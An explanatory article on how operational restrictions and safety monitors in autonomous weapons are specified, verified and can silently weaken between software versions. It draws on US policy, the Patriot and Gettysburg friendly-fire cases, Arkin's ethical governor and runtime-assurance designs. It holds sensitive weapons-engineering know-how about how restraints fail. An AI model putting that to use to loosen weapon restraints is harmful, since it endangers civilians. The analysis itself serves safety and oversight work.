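# Verifying operational restrictions in autonomous weapons software from one version to the next

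## What an operational restriction is, and what checking it means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces limit such weapons in advance to an area, a span of time, a kind of target, or missions that a particular person has authorised. Each of these limits is an operational restriction, and the software or hardware mechanism that enforces it is a restraint. Weapon software changes often, through new releases, retrained recognition models and new mission files. Any such change can weaken a restraint, deliberately or by accident, so someone has to check the restraints again with each version. Developers, commanders, outside testers and foreign governments all have reasons to want that check, but their access to the weapon differs greatly.

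### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The US definitions stand in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a policy directive that dates from 2012. An autonomous weapon, in its terms, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. (The 2012 text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, had "human operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping the adjective changes little.)

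A "specific target group" is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. A missile that an operator sends at one chosen convoy is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any vehicle of a given type is autonomous, even if the two share a seeker, a warhead and most of their code. Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", which means that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to more familiar phrases, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest.

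Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if they rely on crew procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it activates. Because the category depends partly on what the crew does, an engineer could not determine it from the missile's software alone.

Other states define these weapons differently, and the Congressional Research Service reports that international forums have no agreed definition. An inspector and a host government could therefore disagree about whether a munition is an autonomous weapon before they consider its software.

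The US wording is under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear from public sources whether a new text has come out, so the definitions above are those of January 2023. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms over replacing them. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a wider definition. They say the directive's test concerns the human's role, not physical form, so it should also cover higher-level software that assigns targets to drones. This matters for checking restrictions because an update to a planning system could change what a munition attacks without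 changing the munition itself.

### The common restrictions, and one hypothetical weapon

The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The directive covers most other limits only with the general phrase "environmental and operational constraints". An example helps to show what these limits might be, but it has to be invented because, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

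A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its software finds a target, then dives into it. A hypothetical one may attack only radar vehicles, inside a 10 km by 10 km box, for 30 minutes, after an operator authorises the mission. It must abort on command or if it loses its communications link.

| Restriction | In the hypothetical munition | What the restraint depends on |
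|---|---|---|
| Area | A box of 10 km by 10 km | A good estimate of the munition's own position |
| Time | 30 minutes | A clock, and a rule for when it starts: at launch, at authorisation or on entry to the box |
| Target class | Radar vehicles only | An image classifier, the trained model that labels what the camera records |
| Number of attacks | No stated limit | In version 1, the lack of any way back from a dive |
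| Authorisation | An operator authorises the mission | A message that the munition can authenticate |
| Loss of communications | Abort | A timer that runs from the last good message |
| Abort | On command | A working radio, and enough height left to pull away |

Version 2 of the munition has a retrained image classifier, a higher speed and a new re-attack mode, in which the munition pulls out of a failed dive, climbs and searches again.

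The row on the number of attacks covers a limit that nobody wrote for version 1, because that munition could dive only once. The re-attack mode removes this unwritten limit, but a comparison of the two versions' written restrictions would show no difference. The mode also raises a new question about whether the operator's one authorisation covers a second dive at a different vehicle.

### Where a restriction can live

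A restriction can exist in a written order, in settings, in code, or in the trained behaviour of a model. A restriction such as "radar vehicles only" can exist in all four at once.

As a written order, the restriction instructs the crew not to launch the munition at anything other than a radar vehicle. Settings are the values that a crew or planning cell loads for a mission or theatre; here they would include a list of permitted target classes and a minimum confidence score, say 0.90. The code compares the classifier's label with the list and its score with the minimum, and blocks the dive if either comparison fails. The trained behaviour is stored in the classifier's internal numbers, which developers adjust by training it on labelled images. Those numbers determine which objects receive the label "radar vehicle", since no line of the program describes what a radar vehicle looks like.

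Retraining changes only the internal numbers. Suppose version 1 gave a lorry with a folded crane a score of 0.40 as a radar vehicle, and version 2 gives it 0.93. The order, the target list, the threshold and the rule are all unchanged. With version 2's score, the rule runs exactly as written and lets the dive go ahead.

The other three can also change independently. If the order specifies a box 10 km on each side and a planner types 100 km instead, the area grows from 100 to 10,000 square kilometres, while the developer's tests of the boundary code all remain correct. A programmer who adds the re-attack mode may let the second dive skip the clock check that applied to the first. The munition can then attack in minute 34, even though the order and the settings both still give a limit of 30 minutes.

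Written rules can also change while a weapon's software stays the same. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. The report does not concern the software of any weapon, but a revision of this kind can widen what commanders may ask of a weapon without changing any file on it. Orders can also narrow what is permitted without changing the software. If a commander forbids attacks near a village, the order does not affect a munition already in the air unless somebody sends it a new boundary.

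### What counts as a new version

A version is any distinct combination of code, trained model, settings and hardware. By that definition, a crew creates a new version whenever it loads a different geographic box, and no test range could test them all. Officials instead look for a material change, meaning one large enough to require a new test or review, but it is hard to decide which changes are that large.

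Under the Department of Defense directive, an autonomous weapon that needed senior officials' approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, intended target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from before, so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive contains no measure of "substantially". The hypothetical munition's *intended* target set is "radar vehicles" in both versions, even if the objects that the classifier accepts have shifted, so a reviewer would have to catch the retraining as a change of algorithm. The re-attack mode is easier to catch because it adds an operating state, and the directive's testing rules specifically call for extra tests of new operating states.

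Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026 that limits repeated safety reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may order a second review of the same system and use case only if a material change has brought a new risk. The announcement, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, refers to the same system, *configuration* and use case. With the extra word, an official could argue that new settings make a new configuration and justify another review, an argument that is much weaker under the other wording. Both wordings are also somewhat circular, because a second review is often how officials would find out whether a retrained classifier creates new risk.

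Whatever the threshold, nobody can apply it without knowing what changed. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under Pentagon software rules in force since 8 September 2026, teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those records cover how the software was produced and would not show which boundary file a crew loaded on a given day.

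### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that software meets its specification. Validation means checking that software that meets the specification does its job in the field. Software can easily pass one check and fail the other. The Department of Defense directive requires both without defining either.

Take the area restriction. Suppose the specification requires the munition to begin a turn, banked at 45 degrees, when it is 200 metres from the edge of the box. The radius of a level banked turn is

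r = v² / (g · tan φ),

where v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. A munition that flies straight at the edge needs one full radius of forward distance before it runs parallel to it. If version 1 flies at 40 metres per second, the radius is about 163 metres and the munition stays inside with 37 metres to spare. If version 2 flies at 50, the radius is about 255 metres and it crosses the line by 55, before any allowance for wind or for the time it takes to roll into the turn. Both versions begin the turn at 200 metres, so both pass verification. Only version 1 stays in the box.

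Verification is harder for trained behaviour, because no one can write a complete specification of what a radar vehicle looks like. Developers instead set a required score on a fixed set of test images, and meeting it shows how the classifier performs on those images. Even a classifier that never mislabels anything may not do what the commander wants, because the specification itself may be wrong. For example, a civilian weather radar on a lorry is correctly classified as a radar vehicle. An attack on it inside the box and within the 30 minutes would break none of the munition's restrictions, so it would not be a false engagement, which is an attack on something the restrictions forbid. It would still be what the directive calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

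Software that refuses every attack complies with every restriction but is useless as a weapon. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so never engaging would not meet the definition. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable".

### Present, working, switched on

Asking whether a weapon "has" a restraint combines three questions: whether the restraint is present, whether it works, and whether it is switched on in this weapon today. The munition's abort on loss of link is present if the software contains a routine that ends the attack when messages stop arriving. It works if the munition aborts when the link fails, including when a jammer fills the channel with noise that the radio registers as a live signal. It is switched on if the routine is active in this particular airframe, with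 its timer set to 5 seconds and not 5,000. If a technician disables the routine for a bench test and forgets to restore it, the restraint is still present and has passed all its trials, but it will do nothing on the next flight.

The developer is best placed to establish that a restriction is present, because it has the source code, training data and build records. Developers also test whether restrictions work, but they use their own equipment and have an interest in the result. An independent tester can put sample weapons on a range, cut the communications link and watch what happens. This gives better evidence that the restriction works, but only for the version and conditions tested.

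It is up to the operator, who has the actual weapon, to check whether the restraint is on today. The directive requires an interface with "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. This helps, but a status display may draw on the same software whose state is in doubt. The directive also requires a monitoring regime before fielding for weapons that go through senior review. Practice across the Pentagon's AI projects looks less settled. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, three of ten officials did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, from more than 300 projects, and it mixes weapons with surveillance and planning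 tools, some at an early stage. Continuous monitoring is also broader than confirming one setting on one munition, so knowing that a project has it would not tell an operator whether the restraint is on.

A foreign inspector has the least evidence. Without the source code, the inspector can only infer from a demonstration that a restraint is present. The demonstration may show that the restraint works, but only in one weapon and under conditions the host chose. The inspector also cannot confirm that the restraint stays switched on, because the host can load different settings as soon as the inspector leaves.

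## How restraints are written into weapon software

Most restraints in weapon software are rules. A rule takes a few inputs, such as a position, a clock reading or a target label, compares them with stored conditions, and allows or blocks the next step towards an attack. Programmers can usually get the comparison right. Failures tend to come from wrong inputs or from situations that whoever wrote the conditions did not foresee.

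### Interlocks, boundaries and timers

An arming interlock keeps the warhead from exploding until the weapon is safely away from its launcher. It unlocks the fuze only if it detects physical signs of a launch, typically the jolt of acceleration followed by sustained airflow, in the right order and within set times. A dead sensor usually produces a dud. A shared fault is more dangerous, for example if two sensors on one power supply both signal a launch while the munition is still on the ground. After arming, the interlock places no limit on what the munition attacks. It can also interact badly with a new feature, such as the ability to climb away from a failed dive and resume searching. If version 1 of the hypothetical munition arms only at the start of its dive and cannot disarm, version 2 will resume its search with a live warhead.

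To enforce a geographic boundary, the software compares the munition's estimated position with a stored outline. This check fails if the estimate is wrong, as when a jammer blocks satellite navigation and the munition falls back on sensors whose errors grow with time. It can also fail with a perfect estimate if it covers only the munition's current position. A munition that is 300 metres inside the boundary and flying straight towards it at a height of 1,000 metres would pass. If it then dives at 45 degrees, it travels 1,000 metres forward on the way down and strikes something 700 metres outside the boundary. The software therefore has to check the predicted point of impact as well.

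A timer withdraws permission to attack when its interval ends. If the processor restarts at minute 20 and the count begins again from zero, a 30-minute limit becomes a 50-minute one. Designers may add a self-destruct function that destroys a munition if it has found no target when the timer expires or the battery runs low. If this function fails, it can leave live explosive on the ground. When it works, it still detonates a warhead, so it needs its own boundary rule for where that can happen.

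### Air-defence control states and Aegis

Air-defence units work under a control state set by their commander. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. The software takes as inputs the current state and the identity attached to each radar track. It should therefore allow fire at an unidentified track under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

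The state can be out of date, for instance if a commander moves from free to tight while one battery's data link is down. A wrong identity can lead a battery to fire at the wrong object in any state, including hold, since a battery on hold may still fire in self-defence at something its computer labels as an incoming missile.

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, uses more detailed rules, and its operators select the weapon. According to the Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System*, it was designed to cover everything "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets at once. Its computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file, and the whole sequence up to an engagement takes seconds, according to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

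At that speed, a crew has to decide much of its response beforehand. Sailors do this with "doctrine", which here means a stored rule rather than a manual. A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, says of ships in general that crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The Navy does not publish the actual rules or their values. An invented rule might be "if a track is closing on the ship at more than 250 metres per second, below 100 metres, within 30 kilometres, and does not answer as a friend, recommend an engagement". Changing the last clause to "begin the engagement unless an operator stops it" would be a small edit, but it could change the human's role a great deal.

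Such a rule fails if the track file is wrong, or if conditions change and nobody removes it. A crew might write it for a ship sailing alone and then join a carrier, whose jets return low and fast. People can also mistake friendly jets for threats without a stored rule. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18F jets in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that Navy investigators blamed, among other things, too little integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group. That finding concerns the crews and is not evidence that a doctrine rule failed.

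### Target libraries and rare targets

A target library lists the kinds of object that a weapon may attack, with whatever the software needs to recognise them, such as radar frequencies, heat patterns or a trained image classifier. The hypothetical munition's library has one entry, radar vehicles, with a minimum score of 0.90. The chance that an object with that score is a radar vehicle also depends on what else is on the road, so it is not necessarily 90%.

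Suppose that at this threshold the classifier accepts 90% of radar vehicles and 0.5% of civilian trucks, and that the box holds 200 civilian trucks for every radar vehicle. For each radar vehicle in the box, the munition will accept on average 0.9 radar vehicles and 200 × 0.005 = 1.0 trucks. The share of accepted objects that really are radar vehicles is

d / (d + R · f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 200 × 0.005) ≈ 0.47,

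where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and R is the number of trucks per radar vehicle. So only about 47% of the objects that the munition accepts are radar vehicles, and the rest are trucks that its restrictions forbid it to attack. The threshold works as coded throughout.

Testers could easily miss this in a range trial. If they drive equal numbers of radar vehicles and trucks past the camera, R is 1 and the share is 99.4%. A stricter threshold would reject more trucks but also miss more radar vehicles. A developer could raise the share to 90% by cutting false alarms tenfold without losing detections. A planner could get the same result by drawing the box to leave out a main road, if that left 20 trucks per radar vehicle. The area restriction therefore affects how well the target restriction works, although they are separate rules in the software.

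The share also depends on whether the 0.5% applies to each truck or to each image of a truck. If it applies to each image, and the munition takes ten images of every object with independent errors, it will accept nearly 5% of the trucks at least once, and the share falls to about 9%. A truck that resembles a radar vehicle in one image probably resembles it in the next, so the errors are not really independent, and the true share would probably be between 9% and 47%.

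### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Rare targets among many friendly objects were also a problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where coalition forces used Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, against Iraqi ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. That is about one error per 20,000 sorties, but almost one in five of the 11 engagements these figures imply.

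A battery destroyed the first aircraft, a British Tornado, over Kuwait on 22 March as the plane descended towards its base. The second, a US Navy F/A-18, was destroyed near Karbala in Iraq on 2 April. The inquiries found faults in the classification criteria, the identification equipment and the crews' actions, and each kind of fault needs a different repair.

The Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The British board of inquiry noted in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) that the criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide and were "very broad". The board thought that they should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Nothing in its account suggests that the software misapplied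 the criteria, which fitted a descending jet as well as a missile.

Much less is public about the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's task force records that one of the aircraft was mistaken for a ballistic missile, and this must have been the F/A-18. However, the summary that US Central Command released does not explain the mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Nobody outside the classified inquiry can therefore tell whether the criteria in this case were also too broad.

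Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. It passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form, would have prevented the attack. The Patriot computer treated a missing reply as one characteristic of a hostile missile, so the fault made the Tornado more likely to be classified as one.

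The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board's task force found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the campaign, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

The crew that attacked the Tornado complied with its rules of engagement. They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. They also had a poor picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still in transit from the US and they could reach headquarters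 only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that traced part of the wider problem to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers had lost some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic.

In the F/A-18 case, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and their reports made one another more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch. Investigators also found that personnel had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of an NBC report, but the public summary gave no details.

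US Central Command's investigators attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board's longer list of causes is more useful for repairing the system, because a new transponder would protect only that aircraft. The criteria would still match the next friendly jet that failed to reply. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted more operator control over a firing sequence that was "largely automatic", which might well have helped with the Tornado. The case for more operator control is weaker with the F/A-18, because people at three posts were already involved and their agreement reinforced the error.

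### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a far more ambitious set of rules between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding. His "ethical governor", named after the device that regulates a steam engine, checks each attack that a robot's control software proposes and can cancel it before the command reaches the weapon. It is an early relative of the runtime monitor, a separate component that can block or replace the main software's commands.

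Each rule in the governor is a small record. It has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin in the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, a description for the operator, a flag that marks it as active or inactive, and a logical condition. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the condition is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark,

where "discriminated" means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty. Arkin put the laws of war in a long-term store, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission, and mission rules in a short-term one. The governor skips any rule whose flag is inactive, so a prohibition can be present and correctly written but switched off.

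When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements such as "target within kill zone". It lets the attack continue only if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation, a rule requiring the attack, is true. The governor then searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination whose expected harm to civilians and buildings is acceptable, given the target's military importance on a scale of 1 to 5. If it finds none, it suppresses the attack.

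Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and passed the reason to the planning software. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the mission rules required attacks on convoys. The governor rejected a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital, and found one that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It accepted the second point because a table of made-up values permitted limited collateral damage for a target of that importance.

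These scenarios show that the logic works when the facts are correct, but the simulation supplied those facts. A real drone would need sensors and maps to identify the people below as soldiers and the field as a cemetery, and the main objection to the governor is that they often cannot. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes the same objection to autonomous weapons in general. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and the software has only "probabilities, not understanding" to go on. Under the governor's logic, missing facts are more dangerous when they concern prohibitions than when they concern obligations. The robot holds fire if it lacks a fact that an obligation depends on, but if it lacks a fact that a prohibition depends on, such as the presence of a shrine that appears on no map, the prohibition never applies and the attack can go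 ahead.

Arkin acknowledged that he was assuming robots could recognise targets accurately, which he expected to become possible eventually. In his design, each class of target has a minimum level of certainty for the mission. A robot that is less certain than this must hold fire and could manoeuvre for a better look. Arkin argued that robots could behave better in war than human soldiers, though he did not claim they could behave perfectly. One reason he gave was that a robot need not protect its own life and can risk waiting.

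Ramos's own experience lends some support to this comparison. As a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong location after his snipers, machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to it. He concludes that software should inform such decisions but people should make them. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky, which is less cluttered, though the Patriot cases suggest caution even there.

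Waiting for more certainty helps only if the certainty figure is accurate, and the simulation did not test that. Given version 2's score for the crane lorry, the governor would treat the lorry as a radar vehicle, as the munition's own rule does. Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon ever used the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and get "little or no feedback".

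### How much checking MIL-STD-882E requires

Engineers cannot examine every function in a weapon with equal care. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets the minimum scrutiny for each piece of software based on how much control it has and how severe the result of a failure could be. Together, these give an index from 1, which requires the most scrutiny, to 5. For hardware, engineers combine severity with the probability of failure. The standard does not use probability for software because most software is specific to one application and past failure rates are a poor guide to it.

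| Software's degree of control (simplified) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Only supplies safety-related information | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
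| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they do not have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they do not have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

A wrong dive by the hypothetical munition could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. The software that starts the dive belongs in category 2 if independent safety mechanisms have time to stop the dive, and in category 1 otherwise. The index is 1 in both cases. It falls to 2 only if something outside the software must complete the command and there are redundant safeguards. The standard's name for category 1 is "autonomous", but this refers to control over hardware, not the choice of target. A missile that the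 Pentagon's weapons directive classes as semi-autonomous can therefore contain category 1 software.

The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a hazard, from best to worst: designing it out, reducing it through design changes, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and using procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A restriction that exists only as a written order would be in the last and weakest group.

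A program can still go ahead without the required checks. If developers leave out the index 1 tasks, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. Even the full set of tasks might not reveal that fewer than half of the accepted objects are radar vehicles. Analysis of the code would confirm that the threshold works, and testing would expose the problem only if it included a realistic mix of traffic.

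The 2012 text mainly covers accidents that hurt personnel or damage property and the environment. Change 1, an amendment dated 27 September 2023, added civilian harm to what engineers should consider when identifying a system's requirements. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended text as the current edition. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports no change to the control categories or the matrix. The Pentagon plan that led to the amendment gave examples of features that could protect civilians, including a "pre-planned post-launch abort". Under the standard's definitions, an abort could move the dive software from category 1 to category 2 only if it were independent and could act in time. An abort routine running in the same program and reading the same faulty position would not qualify.

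## Separate monitors that can block the weapon's decision

Engineers can put the abort in a separate runtime monitor so that it does not depend on the software it has to stop. The monitor can be small enough to verify thoroughly even if the main software is not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that developers need not repeat this verification when they change only the main software. That would be very useful for a weapon whose classifier changes often, but it is true only for some restrictions and some kinds of change.

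### How the Simplex design works

The Simplex architecture divides control of a vehicle between complex software that nobody has fully verified and simple software that engineers trust. The unverified part, the primary controller, does the difficult work. In the hypothetical munition, it would search for radar vehicles and steer towards them. The backup controller performs one simple manoeuvre, such as a turn into a holding circle in the middle of the box. A monitor and a switch determine which of the two flies the munition. Several times a second, they go through these steps:

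1. The primary controller proposes a command, such as full speed north.
2. The monitor calculates where the munition would be one step later, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point.
4. If the simulated munition stays inside the box and reaches the holding circle, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
5. Otherwise, the switch discards the command and the backup controller takes over.

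The simulation starts from the munition's next position because checking its present one could come too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit the wall but certainly will. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the smaller safe set, which contains only states from which the vehicle can avoid ever breaking one.

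A holding circle is less suitable for a munition than for an ordinary aircraft, because the munition's battery and its 30 minutes will both run out. Its backup needs an end point, perhaps a disposal point inside the box, and the simulation has to include the flight there.

An attack also removes the backup on purpose. Below a certain height the munition cannot pull out of its dive, so the monitor's last useful check comes just above that height, which is roughly

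H = (v²/c)(1 − cos θ) + vτ sin θ,

where v is the speed, c is the acceleration that bends the path upwards, θ is the dive angle and τ is the delay before the munition responds. With a 45-degree dive, c of 20 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, H is about 54 metres at 50 m/s and 97 metres at 70 m/s. In both cases the munition hits the ground within two seconds. If a person walks into view in that time, no monitor can stop the attack.

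Designers must also choose when the primary controller gets control back. An "unlatched" monitor returns it as soon as the danger has passed, while a "latched" one waits for a set condition, such as a person's approval. After an unlatched monitor blocks a dive, the primary controller can propose the same dive a fraction of a second later. If the monitor's inputs are noisy, each proposal is another chance for it to allow the dive by mistake, so latching seems safer for a weapon.

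### The barrier condition

A Simplex monitor switches abruptly from one controller to the other. Other monitors correct the command by degrees, using a rule about how quickly a safety margin may shrink. Hobbs and colleagues describe the vehicle with the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

and require every command to satisfy the barrier condition

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here x is the vehicle's state, a list of numbers such as its position and velocity, and u is the command. f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) describes the command's effect on the state. The safety margin h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. L_f h(x) is the rate at which the margin changes because of the vehicle's existing motion, and L_g h(x)·u is the rate at which the command changes it. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows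 with the margin.

The first two terms add up to the margin's total rate of change. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. The monitor replaces any command that fails the condition with the nearest one that meets it.

Take a munition with rotors, which can brake to a hover where a winged one would have to turn. Let d be its distance from the boundary, v its speed towards the boundary, and a its strongest braking. Ignoring delays for the moment, it can stop in v²/(2a), so the margin is h = d − v²/(2a). If α(h) is simply γh, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses, the condition becomes

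u ≤ a(γh/v − 1),

where u is now acceleration towards the boundary. The table shows the result at 50 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s² and γ of 0.5 per second.

| Distance to boundary | Safety margin h | What the monitor allows |
|---|---|---|
| 325 m | 200 m | Any acceleration up to 10 m/s² |
| 225 m | 100 m | Steady speed, but no acceleration |
| 175 m | 50 m | Braking of at least 5 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

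The guarantee also requires that some command within the vehicle's physical limits always satisfies the condition. Here, full braking satisfies it because it stops the margin from shrinking.

### When version 2 flies faster

With a delay of τ seconds before the brakes respond, the stopping distance is

s = v²/(2a) + vτ.

Suppose version 1 of the rotor-driven munition flies at 50 m/s, brakes at 10 m/s² and has a delay of 0.5 seconds. It needs 125 metres to brake and covers 25 metres during the delay, so the developer sets a simple monitor to brake 150 metres from the boundary. Version 2 flies at 70 m/s and needs 245 + 35 = 280 metres. If nobody changes the monitor, version 2 crosses the boundary at about 51 m/s and stops 130 metres beyond it, even though the monitor has no bug and works as specified.

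The higher speed might come from a change to the main software alone. That would not contradict Hobbs and colleagues' claim about verification, which concerns monitors that keep the vehicle safe whatever the main software does. A fixed 150-metre trigger does not meet that standard, because it relies on the main software to stay at or below 50 m/s. A monitor that measured the speed and recalculated the distance would keep both versions inside the box.

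Even the better monitor uses fixed values for braking and delay. If version 2 also carries a heavier battery that cuts its braking to 8 m/s², it needs 341 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 10 m/s² will let it overshoot by 61 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model behind it. One remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the model, for wind or weaker brakes, and require the barrier condition to hold for every value within the bounds. This requires a larger margin, so the munition can use less of its box.

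A developer who retrains only the classifier can keep the boundary monitor's proof. If the weapon's weight, motors, sensors or processor timing changes, someone has to check the proof's assumptions again, even if the monitor's code is identical.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Of the fielded monitors covered here, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest record, having entered service in late 2014. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would meet the ground or a buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

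In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, perhaps because its count is older.

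These saves are good evidence that a monitor can take over from a primary controller in an emergency. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because no pilot wants to hit the ground, whereas a weapon's monitor may block an attack that its commander wants. Even with Auto GCAS, the designers gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and in a study during its development, one pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so.

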